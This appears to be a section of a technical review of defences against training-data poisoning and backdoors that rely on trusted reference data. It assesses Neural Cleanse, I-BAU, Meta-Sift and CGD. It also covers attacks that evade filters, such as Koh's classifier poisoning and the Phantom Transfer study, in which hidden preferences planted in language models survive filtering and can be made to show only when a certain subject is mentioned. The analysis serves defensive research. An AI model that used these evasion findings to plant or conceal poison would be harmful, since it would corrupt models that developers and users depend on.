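*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the trigger. For each of the ten animals, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model label every reference photo it is pasted on as that animal. For most animals, the patch has to cover much of the picture. If a tiny patch is enough for "dog", the model probably has a backdoor that leads to "dog", and the patch is a rough copy of its trigger. The defender then pastes the patch on some of the reference photos, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model a little further so that it learns to ignore the patch.

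This depends on the trigger being small and the same in every image. A faint pattern spread over the whole image, or a trigger whose shape varies between images, may not show up as an unusually small patch.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, drop the search class by class. Their method, I-BAU, solves

min over θ of max over δ of (1/*m*) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

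where θ stands for the model's internal numbers, (x_i, y_i) are the *m* reference photos with their labels, and δ is a single change, limited in size, that the method adds to all of the photos. The inner problem finds the change that does the most damage to the model's answers, and the outer one adjusts the model to withstand it. This is bilevel optimisation, in which one problem is nested inside another: every adjustment to the model also alters which change is the most damaging, and the method takes this into account when it calculates the adjustment. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or which class it leads to. It does need the trigger to behave roughly like a limited change that works on any photo.

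Both methods use a few hundred photos to continue training a network that may have millions of internal numbers. The reference set has to expose the backdoor and preserve everything else the model has learned, so its size matters more than it does for a filter. Representativeness matters for the same reason. A later section covers Wei and colleagues' comparison of repairs with reference sets from different sources. These methods have little to find in a targeted attack on one particular photo of a fox, because the attack has no trigger that works on other photos.

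### Poison that a perfect reference would not expose

Koh and colleagues' attacks on spam filters and other classifiers, often cited as evidence that data cleaning fails, evaded five defences, none of which used trusted data. One defence removes points far from the centre of their class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The others remove points that a model trained on all the data fits badly, points that don't fit the dataset's main directions of variation, or points far from their nearest neighbours.

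A reference set should help some of these filters. Koh and colleagues mention a 2018 detector that measures distances only to trusted points, so poisons placed close together no longer make one another look normal. But it also rejects clean points that are unlike any trusted point. They call it an open question whether a small trusted set can defeat attackers without losing those clean points.

A reference set would have changed little for the two filters based on class centres, because a few per cent of poison hardly moves the centres. In some experiments, Koh and colleagues therefore designed the poison to pass versions of these filters fitted only to the clean data. The error on the spam data still rose from 3% to between 18% and 24%. A defender who knew the true class centres exactly would have let in nearly the same points.

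Koh and colleagues doubt that filtering would work even with a perfect model of the clean data. In the 10,000-dimensional example from the previous section, a typical clean point lies about 100σ from the mean. If near-copies of one such point make up 3% of a dataset, the dataset's mean moves by 0.03 × 100σ = 3σ. Each copy is a plausible draw from the clean distribution and only the number of copies is suspicious, so a filter that examines points one by one has no basis for rejecting any of them.

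### Hidden preferences in language models

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied the question in language models. Their attack builds on subliminal learning, a 2025 finding that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's preferences from unrelated text, such as strings of numbers. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a particular target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it give brief answers to tens of thousands of everyday requests. They removed every answer in which they could detect the preference and trained other models on the rest, which included a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

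The trained models still took on the preference in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target. The measure was the share of 50 questions of the type "Name your favourite ..." that the model answered with the target. This share stayed near zero after training on clean answers. Subliminal learning had mostly failed between different families of models, but here answers from Google's Gemma-3 also passed the preference on to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

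Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences, counting a control that removes a random tenth of the data. The word-frequency filters flag examples containing words more common in the suspect dataset than in a clean one. The judges are language models that read the examples. "Informed" defences had knowledge that no real defender would have, such as the target and how the attack worked. Four other methods convert each example into a list of numbers and look for suspicious clusters or outliers. The table shows the attack's success against GPT-4.1 mini after each defence.

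| Defence | Clean reference data? | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | No | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | Yes, loosely matched | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | Yes, closely matched | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge | No | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | No | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | No | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
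| Activation Clustering | No | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral Signatures | No | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | No | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation Forest | No | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Trained poison classifier | Yes, plus labelled poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance, but paraphrasing and the trained classifier clearly had an effect. On this model, paraphrasing cut the average over the four targets from about 60% to 33%, though Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. It helped less on the larger GPT-4.1.

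The informed word-frequency filter is the most direct test of whether poisoned examples can be told apart from clean ones. Its reference data came from the same teacher, given the same instruction to be brief but not the hidden preference. The data was clean, large and about as well matched as reference data can be. The filter still removed only 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples, roughly the share such a filter removes from clean data. These filters do work on easier attacks, and the basic version caught every example that contained a conspicuous trigger word, with no false positives.

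A near-perfect reference set is not enough if the method compares the wrong thing. Counting words misses whatever transmits the preference, which nobody has yet identified. Draganov and colleagues suspect it is subtle patterns of wording that different models associate with the same subjects.

The poisoned and clean answers do differ slightly, though. The classifier was trained on labelled samples of clean answers and the four kinds of poison, and it identified which of the five an answer was about 30% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. That was enough to stop the pro-Stalin attack but not the other three. Real defenders would not have labelled samples of the poison. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers notice a difference.

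The experiment was harsher than most real cases because all the examples in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so *ρ* was 1. Methods that look for a suspicious minority had no clean majority to compare it with. A filter that only deletes examples could not have lowered *ρ*, because all the remaining examples would still have been poisoned.

### Does a leaky filter still help?

Defenders of filtering can reply that a filter can reduce the harm without catching every bad example. Suppose the company has 1,000 bad photos among its 50,000, and a filter removes 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. That leaves 100 bad photos and 46,550 good ones, and *ρ* falls from 2% to about 0.2%. The company loses 2,450 good photos, probably including some of its only photos of dogs in snow. If the filter removes 5% of both kinds, *ρ* stays at 2%, and the filter does no better than deleting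 photos at random. The word-frequency filters performed about this poorly against Phantom Transfer.

The benefit of lowering *ρ* depends on the attack. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was as potent as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so adding trusted data should weaken the attack even if no filter can find the poison. The attack also worked much better through answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, than through answers with little room for variation. A defender who can't recognise the poison could therefore still require the open-ended examples to come from a trusted source.

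Other attacks depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Adding clean data doesn't help against such an attack, but filtering can. A filter that catches 90% of the poison forces the attacker to place 2,500 documents to get 250 through, while one that catches 5% raises the number only to about 263.

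Koh and colleagues also report evidence for simple filters. None of the older attacks they tried got past the defences, and earlier work had proved that the filters based on class centres limit the damage to an acceptable level on two of their four datasets. An attacker who must stay within a filter's limits has fewer harmful points to choose from, and sometimes too few to do much damage.

A filter that stops 90% of known poisons may stop hardly any of those that an attacker has designed to evade it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine intelligence officers who break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and then flood public code collections with poison that passes them. They recommend using filters alongside secure infrastructure, examining the trained model, and monitoring it while it is in use.

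Examining the model can also miss poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues asked the poisoned models about their preferences, a judge found something odd in every test of the pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% of the tests of an unpoisoned one. They then made a version that shows the preference only when a prompt mentions a certain subject, and direct questions exposed that preference far less often.

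## How can a reference set be turned into weights on the training data?

Ren and colleagues recalculate their weights at every training step, whereas Sundara Pandian and Baheri calculate theirs once, from the data alone, before they train the model. They weight each example by its density ratio, which is how much more likely the example is under the clean distribution than under the main dataset's distribution.

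Their controllers, or policies, learn by *behavioural cloning*, which means imitating recorded behaviour. An example is a whole recording of a machine at work, which gives the machine's state, its action and, in their data, a reward at each step. The loss of a policy on a recording is the sum over all steps of −ln(the probability the policy gives to the recorded action), so a good imitator has a low loss. The derivation does not depend on machines, so an example could equally be a photo with its label.

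### From a density ratio to a classifier

The defender wants the policy with the lowest average loss on clean data, but has mostly a mixture of clean and bad data. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives a way around this:

Σ p_clean(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · [p_clean(x) / p(x)] · loss(x)

Weighting multiplies each example's loss in the main dataset by w(x) = p_clean(x)/p(x). With the right weights, the average over the contaminated dataset equals the average loss on clean data.

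Nobody knows p_clean or p, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Suppose that one kind of recording makes up 10% of clean data and 5% of the main dataset. If we draw 1,000 recordings from the reference set and 1,000 from the main dataset, about 100 of the first and 50 of the second will be of this kind. A classifier that has to guess where such a recording came from should therefore give the reference set a probability of 100/150, or 2/3. The odds are 2/3 to 1/3, or 2, which is also 10% divided by 5%. In general, the ideal classifier's output is

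d(x) = p_clean(x) / (p_clean(x) + p(x)), so d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = p_clean(x) / p(x)

The classifier must be trained on equal numbers of photos from both sources. If the company trained it on its 200 checked photos and all 50,000 others, the odds would be 250 times too small.

The method needs no labelled examples of poison, and in principle it can counter an attack that defeats filters. In the previous section's example, near-copies of one plausible point made up 3% of a dataset, and only their number was suspicious. If such points make up 0.01% of clean data, their density ratio is about 0.003, and weighting them by that ratio reduces their total influence to roughly 0.01%.

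A small reference set can't show how common rare examples should be. If a type of example makes up 0.01% of clean data, a reference set of 200 will probably contain none, so the classifier can't distinguish that rate from zero. The weights of rare but genuine examples then fall along with those of poisoned ones.

A classifier that separates the two sources perfectly would also be useless. Good recordings in the main dataset come from the same distribution as the reference set, so the ideal classifier can't tell them apart and gives them a *d* of about one half or more. But a large network can memorise a small reference set. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that a classifier trained in this way tends towards 1 on everything in the reference set and 0 on everything else. Every example in the main dataset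 then gets the same minimal weight, so the company is effectively doing ordinary training on all its data. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns of a similar problem when the main dataset is much larger than the reference set, and proposes adding a term to the classifier's training to counter it. A defender can check for memorisation by holding back part of the reference set. If the classifier gives the held-back recordings a much lower *d* than the ones it trained on, the weights aren't trustworthy.

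### What clipping does

The odds d/(1 − d) change sharply when *d* is close to one. An output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999, so a tiny error could let a single recording dominate the training. Sundara Pandian and Baheri therefore clip the weights to between 0.001 and 2.

Suppose the distributions of good and bad recordings don't overlap. A good recording's density under the main dataset's distribution is then (1 − *ρ*) times its density under the clean distribution, so its ideal weight is 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is 2 at *ρ* = 0.5 and 5 at *ρ* = 0.8. A bad recording's ideal weight is zero.

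At *ρ* = 0.8, clipping lowers the weight of every good recording from 5 to 2. This does no harm, because multiplying all the losses by the same number doesn't change which policy has the lowest total. The bad recordings keep a weight of 0.001 each, so although they outnumber the good ones four to one, they hold only 0.2% of the total weight.

Clipping matters more when good and bad data overlap. Let *ρ* = 0.8 again, and suppose that clean data is half slow movements and half fast ones. The attacker adds equal numbers of slow movements that look entirely normal and movements that are obviously wrong. Normal-looking slow movements now make up 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 50% of the main dataset, so their ideal weight is 1. Fast ones make up 10%, so theirs is 5. With these weights, both kinds count equally, as they do in the clean data. Clipping reduces the weight of fast movements to 2, so they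 account for about 29% of the total weight instead of half. The policy will then favour slow movements wherever it has to compromise between the two.

### Does the guarantee depend on contamination?

Sundara Pandian and Baheri prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best available one, measured by average loss on clean data. They describe it as independent of the contamination rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is

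4C·R + 2BC·√(2 ln 80 / n) + 2B(1 + C)²·e + 2B·b + η

Here *C* is the cap on the weights, *n* the number of recordings in the main dataset, and *B* the largest possible loss on one recording. *R* measures how easily the available policies can fit random noise, and *η* is how far training ends above the lowest weighted loss. The classifier's error, *e*, is the average gap between its output and the ideal *d*. The clipping bias, *b*, is the average change that clipping makes to the ideal weights.

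The contamination rate enters the formula only indirectly, through *b*. For *b* to be zero, the cap must be at least 1/(1 − *ρ*), the largest value the ideal weight can take. (The floor must also be no higher than the smallest ideal weight, but a floor of 0.001 adds almost nothing.) A defender who expects more contamination therefore needs a higher cap, which makes the other terms larger.

The loss always lies between zero and *B*, so a limit of *B* or more guarantees nothing. The fourth column of the table gives the classifier error at which the term for that error alone reaches *B*. The last column gives the second term for 1,000 recordings, roughly the size of some datasets in the experiments.

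| *ρ* | Lowest cap without bias | (1 + C)² | Classifier error that makes the limit useless | Sampling term, *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 0.056 | 0.37*B* |
| 0.8 | 5 | 36 | 0.014 | 0.94*B* |
| 0.9 | 10 | 121 | 0.004 | 1.87*B* |

A defender could set the cap at 10 and get the same guarantee for every *ρ* up to 0.9. The claim is true in that sense, but this is the weak guarantee in the last row. Real independence from *ρ* would be surprising, because at *ρ* = 0.9 only 100 of 1,000 recordings are good, and weighting cannot make them as informative as the 500 good ones at *ρ* = 0.5.

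The cap stays at 2 in the experiments, which is high enough only for *ρ* up to 0.5. At *ρ* = 0.8, with no overlap between good and bad data, the clipping bias is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Its term in the limit is then 1.2*B*, so the guarantee is uninformative even though clipping does no harm in this case. The proof compares the weighted loss with the true clean loss, so a uniform change of scale counts as an error. Rescaling the weights to average one would remove this bias, but Sundara Pandian and Baheri choose not to, because they want to keep an absolute scale of trustworthiness.

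The size of the reference set, *m*, doesn't appear in the limit and matters only through the classifier's error, which the theorem takes as given. A company with 200 checked photos therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether 200 are enough. It also can't measure *e*, because that would require knowing the true density ratio.

### What the main dataset has to contain

Weights can only make existing examples count for more or less. The derivation divides by p(x), so every kind of example in clean data must also occur in the main dataset, a condition called absolute continuity.

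In the mixture model, this condition holds whenever *ρ* is below one, because a fraction 1 − *ρ* of the main dataset is drawn from the clean distribution. A real attacker need not spread the damage evenly. Suppose an attacker alters every recording of an emergency stop and nothing else, and these recordings make up 2% of the main dataset. Even a perfect classifier can only remove them, which leaves the policy with no examples of emergency stops to learn from. The reference set may well contain a few good examples, but the policy never trains on it.

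A small dataset can miss rare kinds of clean data even without an attack. If one clean recording in 10,000 shows a certain fault, a dataset of 1,000 recordings will probably not contain it.

In the opposite case, the main dataset contains good examples of a kind missing from the reference set, and weighting by similarity to the reference set wastes them. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) describes a case in which all the extra recordings are useful but lie outside the expert's distribution. Weighting by closeness to the expert gives each of them a small weight, so the policy learns mainly from the few expert recordings. The paper's proposed remedy is to score a recorded action by whether it improves on the policy's own action, instead of by how closely it resembles the expert's behaviour.

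### The experiments

Sundara Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated bodies that have to move forwards (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d). They say their data came from the "medium" datasets of D4RL, a benchmark for learning from recorded data. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) generated the medium data with a controller whose training they stopped early, so it is competent but well short of expert. The reference set was 20% of the "expert trajectories", kept separate from the main dataset.

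The researchers corrupted 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the recordings in one of four ways:

- They reversed the sign of every positive reward.
- They added slight noise to the states, with a standard deviation of 5% of each feature's own.
- They shuffled the record of which state followed which action in the later part of a recording.
- They added heavy noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical range.

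They compared their method with ordinary behavioural cloning and with BCQ and BRAC, two methods that also learn from the rewards. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 50 test runs in an uncorrupted simulator.

The weighted method kept over 80% of its clean performance up to *ρ* = 0.6 under all four kinds of corruption. It beat the best competitor in about 93% of the comparisons, by the widest margin when the actions were noisy. It did 3% to 7% worse in a few cases with little state noise, where weighting could not help much.

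These results are less informative than they look. Ordinary behavioural cloning doesn't use rewards, so reversing them should not affect it. Reversing them could even harm the weighted method if its classifier takes rewards as input, because it may then discard recordings whose states and actions are good. The four corruptions also aren't designed to be effective or hard to detect, as an attacker's might be. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) plant a clean-label backdoor by adding a visual trigger to demonstrations, and then show the trigger at the moments when it does most damage. In principle, a classifier could detect a trigger that occurs in the main dataset and never in the reference set, but these experiments don't test whether it would detect a faint one in a few per cent of recordings. In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri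 (2026) add a hash check to the method and concede that very finely modelled attacks could cause it difficulties.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Sundara Pandian and Baheri put ordinary behavioural cloning at 1 − 0.8*ρ* of its clean performance, which would be 68% at *ρ* = 0.4, yet they also report that it falls below 50% at about that point. For their own method they report returns (total rewards per run) above 10,000 on HalfCheetah and of 6,000 to 6,500 on Walker2d. On robomimic's *D4RL* page, part of the documentation of a robot-learning codebase, four standard methods trained on uncorrupted medium data have much lower returns, about 5,400 to 5,700 on HalfCheetah and 3,400 to 3,800 on Walker2d. Even with expert data, those methods reach only about 5,000 on Walker2d. A different version of the data or the simulator may explain the gap. Pandian and Kshetri, for example,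 use recordings from another collection, Minari.

The strangest results are at *ρ* = 1.0, where the main dataset contains no clean recordings, the ideal weight 1/(1 − *ρ*) is infinite, and neither theorem applies. Good performance is still possible with slight state noise or reversed rewards, which leave most of the useful information intact. But on HalfCheetah with noisy actions, the weighted method scored above 10,000, while ordinary behavioural cloning fell to about 2,500. All the recordings had the same kind of noise, and with about 1,000 steps in each, the average amount of noise would hardly vary between recordings, so it is difficult to see how choosing among them could quadruple the score.

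A comparison with a policy trained on the reference set alone would help to explain such results, but the paper doesn't include one. If the "expert trajectories" come from a standard D4RL dataset of a million steps, 20% of them would be around 200 recordings of HalfCheetah, which might be enough to train a good policy without the main dataset. Even the uncorrupted medium recordings would then come from a different distribution than the reference set, so the mixture model would not describe the experiment at any *ρ*.

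### An earlier method that trains on the reference set too

Xu and colleagues did make this comparison. Their method also uses a classifier to weight behavioural cloning, but they designed it for mixtures of expert and poor behaviour and did not consider an attacker. Sundara Pandian and Baheri call it the closest method to their own but do not include it in their tests.

Their classifier treats the main dataset as unlabelled, since some of it may be as good as the reference set. They correct its training objective using an assumed share of good data. If that share is right, the classifier's ideal output is the probability that an example is good. The classifier also receives the current policy's probability for the recorded action, so policy and classifier improve together. This extra input helps when, for example, the reference set contains only the ends of expert recordings and the main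 dataset only the beginnings, so that the states alone look unfamiliar.

In one set of tests, Xu and colleagues divided ten expert recordings between the reference set and a main dataset with 1,000 recordings of random behaviour. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Task | Expert recordings in reference set | Expert share of steps in main dataset | Reference set alone | Main dataset alone, unweighted | Weighted method |
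|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 | 12% | 74.8 | 3.1 | 87.2 |
| Hopper | 1 | 29% | 24.2 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 7 | 0.3% | 24.8 | 2.2 | 43.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 0.9% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

With one expert recording as a reference, weighting raised Hopper's score from 24 to 87, so the main dataset contributed something that the reference set lacked. Weighting had almost no effect on HalfCheetah. Random Hoppers fall over quickly, so their recordings are short, whereas a random HalfCheetah continues for the full 1,000 steps. Counted by steps, *ρ* was therefore about 0.71 for Hopper and 0.99 for HalfCheetah.

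The range of the weights may have contributed to the difference. Xu and colleagues weight each example in the main dataset by 1/(1 − *d*) and clip *d* to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights run from about 1.1 to 10. Even a perfect classifier could make a good step count only nine times as much as a bad one. In the last row of the table, bad steps would still receive about 92% of the main dataset's total weight, compared with about 5% under Sundara Pandian and Baheri's weight limits of 0.001 and 2.

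Xu and colleagues weight each step separately, which can save the good part of a recording that somebody altered for a few seconds. Sundara Pandian and Baheri give the whole recording one weight, so they lose the good part along with the bad, but their classifier can detect inconsistencies that only show over time, such as states in an impossible order.

Xu and colleagues also train the policy on the reference set itself. If the classifier fails, the policy still has some good examples to learn from, including kinds the main dataset lacks. However, a bad recording in the reference set then affects the policy directly as well as through the weights.

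## How clean must the reference set be?

Suppose a fraction *ρ* of the main dataset and a fraction *q* of the reference set are bad, the bad examples in both come from the same distribution, and good and bad examples don't overlap. An ideal density-ratio classifier then gives each bad example in the main dataset a weight of *q*/*ρ*, instead of the zero it would get if the reference set were clean. Together, the bad examples hold *ρ* × *q*/*ρ* = *q* of the total weight, so even perfect weighting only replaces the main dataset's contamination rate with that of the reference set.

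If two of the company's 200 checked photos are bad (*q* = 0.01) and 1,000 of its 50,000 other photos are too (*ρ* = 0.02), each bad photo gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted dataset is as contaminated as one with 500 bad photos, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. If *q* is larger than *ρ*, weighting increases the contamination.

Other defences use the reference set differently, and some of them break down much sooner.

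### Five defences with contaminated reference sets

Zeng and colleagues put bad examples into the reference sets of five defences. Three have already come up: Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, which repair a trained model, and MW-Net, which learns weights for training examples. The fourth detects traces that a trigger leaves in an image's frequencies. The fifth, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), uses the reference set to train 256 clean models and 256 with backdoors, and learns from them to tell whether a whole model has a backdoor. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

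| Defence | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean reference set | Bad examples added | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisons caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Attack success | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
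| MW-Net | Accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

According to the paper's abstract, all five defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim. The table supports it only for I-BAU. The reference set was exactly 1% poisoned for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net. The table covers only one attack and one level of contamination per defence, so it doesn't show where any of them starts to fail. The 62.67% for Neural Cleanse is also puzzling, because the paper reports the same figure for a randomly selected reference set, which should have contained about 50 poisons, not 30.

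Still, the differences between the defences are large, and the way each one works explains much of them.

The frequency detector treats its 100 images as examples of clean images. All the poisons in this test carried the same trigger, so once one of them counts as clean, the detector probably takes the trigger as a sign that an image is clean. That would explain why the detector did far worse than guessing.

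MNTD probably fails for a similar reason. It trains its "clean" models on the contaminated reference set, so they may learn the backdoor too, and the detector would then be comparing backdoored models with other backdoored models.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU use the reference photos to teach the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger, and a poison among those photos teaches the opposite lesson. Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater sensitivity to its adding the trigger to fewer photos. For example, if one method adds it to 200 photos and the other to 50, then 30 poisons in the first case and eight in the second are about equally strong opposition. (I-BAU's formula, as given earlier, changes every reference photo, so the difference must lie in how the method runs in practice.)

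MW-Net held up best, keeping more than half of its advantage over ordinary training when a fifth of its reference labels were wrong, the same share as in the main dataset. It responds to the average error on the reference set, so each example in a set of 100 has only about a hundredth of the influence. The wrong labels were also random, and random errors partly cancel out. If a fifth of the reference examples had instead had a yellow square and the label "dog", they would all have pushed training in the same direction, but the study doesn't test that case.

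De-Pois could spread a mistake in its trusted data further than any of these, because its generator turns each trusted example into many synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could get its trusted data from reputable users, but those users could still supply bad data.

### The odds of a clean draw

If a defender draws *m* examples at random from the main dataset, the probability that all of them are good is (1 − *ρ*)^*m*. At *ρ* = 1%, that is about 37% for 100 examples and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. In the experiment, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and MNTD each used a reference set of 1,000 examples. At *ρ* = 1%, a random draw of that size contains eight or more bad examples about 78% of the time, and eight were enough to remove most of I-BAU's effect.

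The defender can inspect the sampled examples, but this helps only if people can see the poison. Five of the 16 attacks in Zeng and colleagues' inspection study changed only the image, and annotators missed over 86% of those poisons. If they caught 14% of the poisons among the defender's 100 examples, the chance of an entirely clean set would rise only from 37% to 42%.

The annotators also rejected about 9% of the clean images, so they rejected these poisons only about one and a half times as often as clean images. If the defender replaces every rejected image with another inspected one to get back to 100, the chance falls from 42% to about 39%.

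Inspection works much better when the labels are wrong. Annotators missed 11% of the poisons when both image and label had changed. At that rate, a set of 100 is entirely clean about 90% of the time, but a set of 1,000 is only about a third of the time.

### When the poison is very rare

A random sample is much more likely to be clean when an attack needs few examples. In the language-model experiment mentioned earlier (Souly and others, 2025), about 250 malicious documents were enough for the attack to work. If a training corpus of 10 million documents contained 250 of these, *ρ* would be 0.0025%, and a random draw of 1,000 documents would be entirely clean about 97.5% of the time, without any inspection.

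The defender now has a reference set that contains no example of the poison. A filter that looks for anything unusual may still find the 250 poisoned documents if they look unlike normal text. But 1,000 clean documents also lack many harmless things that occur once in 40,000 documents, such as rare languages or odd file formats, and the defender can't use the reference set to tell these from the attack. Drawing more documents doesn't help much, because the defender would need about 28,000 to have an even chance of including a poisoned document, and would then have to recognise it.

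A pure reference set is therefore easy to get when poison is rare and hardest to get when it is common, as with the 1% above. When poison is rare, the set also provides less information about the attack.

### Searching for a clean subset

Meta-Sift, Zeng and colleagues' own method, looks for the division of a dataset in which a model trained on one part does worst on the other. Trying every division is impossible for 50,000 images, so it uses an approximation:

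1. It trains a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with equal weights.
2. In a second pass, a small network turns the classifier's current error on each image into a weight between zero and one. The method adjusts this network so that a classifier trained on the highly weighted images does badly on the others.
3. It repeats this with different random seeds to get five pairs of classifier and weighting network.
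4. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image, once for each pair, and averages the five weights. The images with the highest averages in each class form the reference set.

The alterations in the last step usually don't change how a clean image is classified, so an image whose weight stays high is more likely to be clean. In one test, the method could select over 5,000 images with the alterations before a poisoned one got in, but only about 280 without them.

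Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 under twelve attack settings, with three runs each, and report that every set of 1,000 images it selected was entirely clean. It also selected clean sets from traffic signs, celebrity faces and parts of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The selected images worked as a reference set for I-BAU. On traffic signs with a BadNets backdoor, attack success after I-BAU was about 11% with the selected images, 13% with randomly chosen clean images, and 97% with a random sample of the poisoned data.

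The method requires the poison to be a minority. It still selected clean sets when 40% of the affected data was bad, but at 50% its selections contained roughly a quarter to two-thirds as many poisoned examples as random selections. It also can't reliably select much more than 5% of a dataset across attacks. This is enough for most defences that need a reference set, but too little to train a good model on.

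A more serious worry is an attacker who knows how Meta-Sift works. Zeng and colleagues tested two such attacks, adding noise to the poisoned images so that they looked normal either to a classifier trained on clean data or to the weighting networks from an earlier run. Meta-Sift, retrained on the altered dataset, again selected 1,000 clean images every time. But the noise had ruined some of the attacks. The success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, fell from 100% to below 10%, so keeping out those images proves little. BadNets still succeeded about 90% of the time, which makes it the better test, but its poisoned images are also mislabelled and easier to find. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack could get past the method.

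Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking to remove suspected poison by discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. In a dataset with 500 clean-label poisons, this removed between 24 and 105 of them on average, depending on the attack, compared with ten for random removal. This is consistent with the reported purity, since the remaining poisons could all lie in the middle of the ranking. A method can therefore be good at finding some clean images without being good at finding the poison.

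### Using another model as a judge

A defender can also get help from a model that somebody else trained on different data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP, a publicly available model that learned to match images with captions. Without further training, it can estimate how well a photo fits the word "dog". Their method, CGD, gives every training example two scores:

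- The first is CLIP's error on the example's label, −ln(the probability CLIP gives to that label). A fox with the label "dog" scores high.
- The second is the error of a model trained on the suspect data itself for five passes. A clean-label backdoor image tends to score low, because the model learns the trigger quickly.

The method counts an example as clean if it is outside the highest 20% on the first score and outside the lowest 20% on the second, which keeps around 70% of the data. It then trains the model further on this clean subset and, using CLIP's outputs as a guide, makes it unlearn the labels of the most suspicious examples. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97% to 0.2%.

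Xu and colleagues also gave the subset they had selected as clean to other defences. Against classic backdoors such as BadNets, a repair method called Mode Connectivity Repair reduced attack success to 1.4% with the selected subset, compared with 51% with a truly clean 5% of the data. But I-BAU did worse with the selected subset, leaving attack success at 26% rather than 17%. These comparisons can't separate the effect of purity from that of size, because the selected subset was about 14 times as large. A subset of 35,000 images that is 99.9% clean still contains 35 poisoned images. In a test with a deliberately weakened trigger, some poisoned images did get into the selected subset, but they carried little of the trigger and attack success stayed below 3%.

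The method depends on CLIP being good at the task. On SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, CLIP is right only 13% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and one attack still succeeded every time after the defence. The second score may also work less well against rare poison, because a model may not learn a rare trigger within five passes. The clean-label attacks in these experiments had a much higher poison rate, 50%.

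The defender also has to trust CLIP. The version in these experiments was trained on LAION-2B, a web dataset similar to one that Carlini and colleagues showed an attacker could poison. Xu and colleagues therefore tested CGD with a backdoored CLIP model. CGD still removed the main model's backdoor and didn't pass on CLIP's, even when the two backdoors shared a trigger and target class. However, the trigger was a simple patch, which the second score can detect without CLIP.

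### Working with a mostly clean set

Some methods can manage without a pure set. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, keep all the training images and slightly alter the untrusted ones, so that as a group they resemble the reference set. They measure resemblance by the Wasserstein distance. If each collection is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to move the earth from one pile's shape to the other's. Mendata solves

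min over δ of max over h of [average h(untrusted images + δ) − average h(reference images)] + λ · Σ‖δ_j‖²

where δ_j is the change to untrusted image *j*, and h is a small network that works on a summary of each image's features and can't vary too steeply. The inner problem finds the h that best separates the two groups, and its value approximates the distance between them. The outer problem changes the images to reduce it. The last term keeps the changes small, though in the experiments Huang and colleagues set λ to zero and limited the number of rounds instead.

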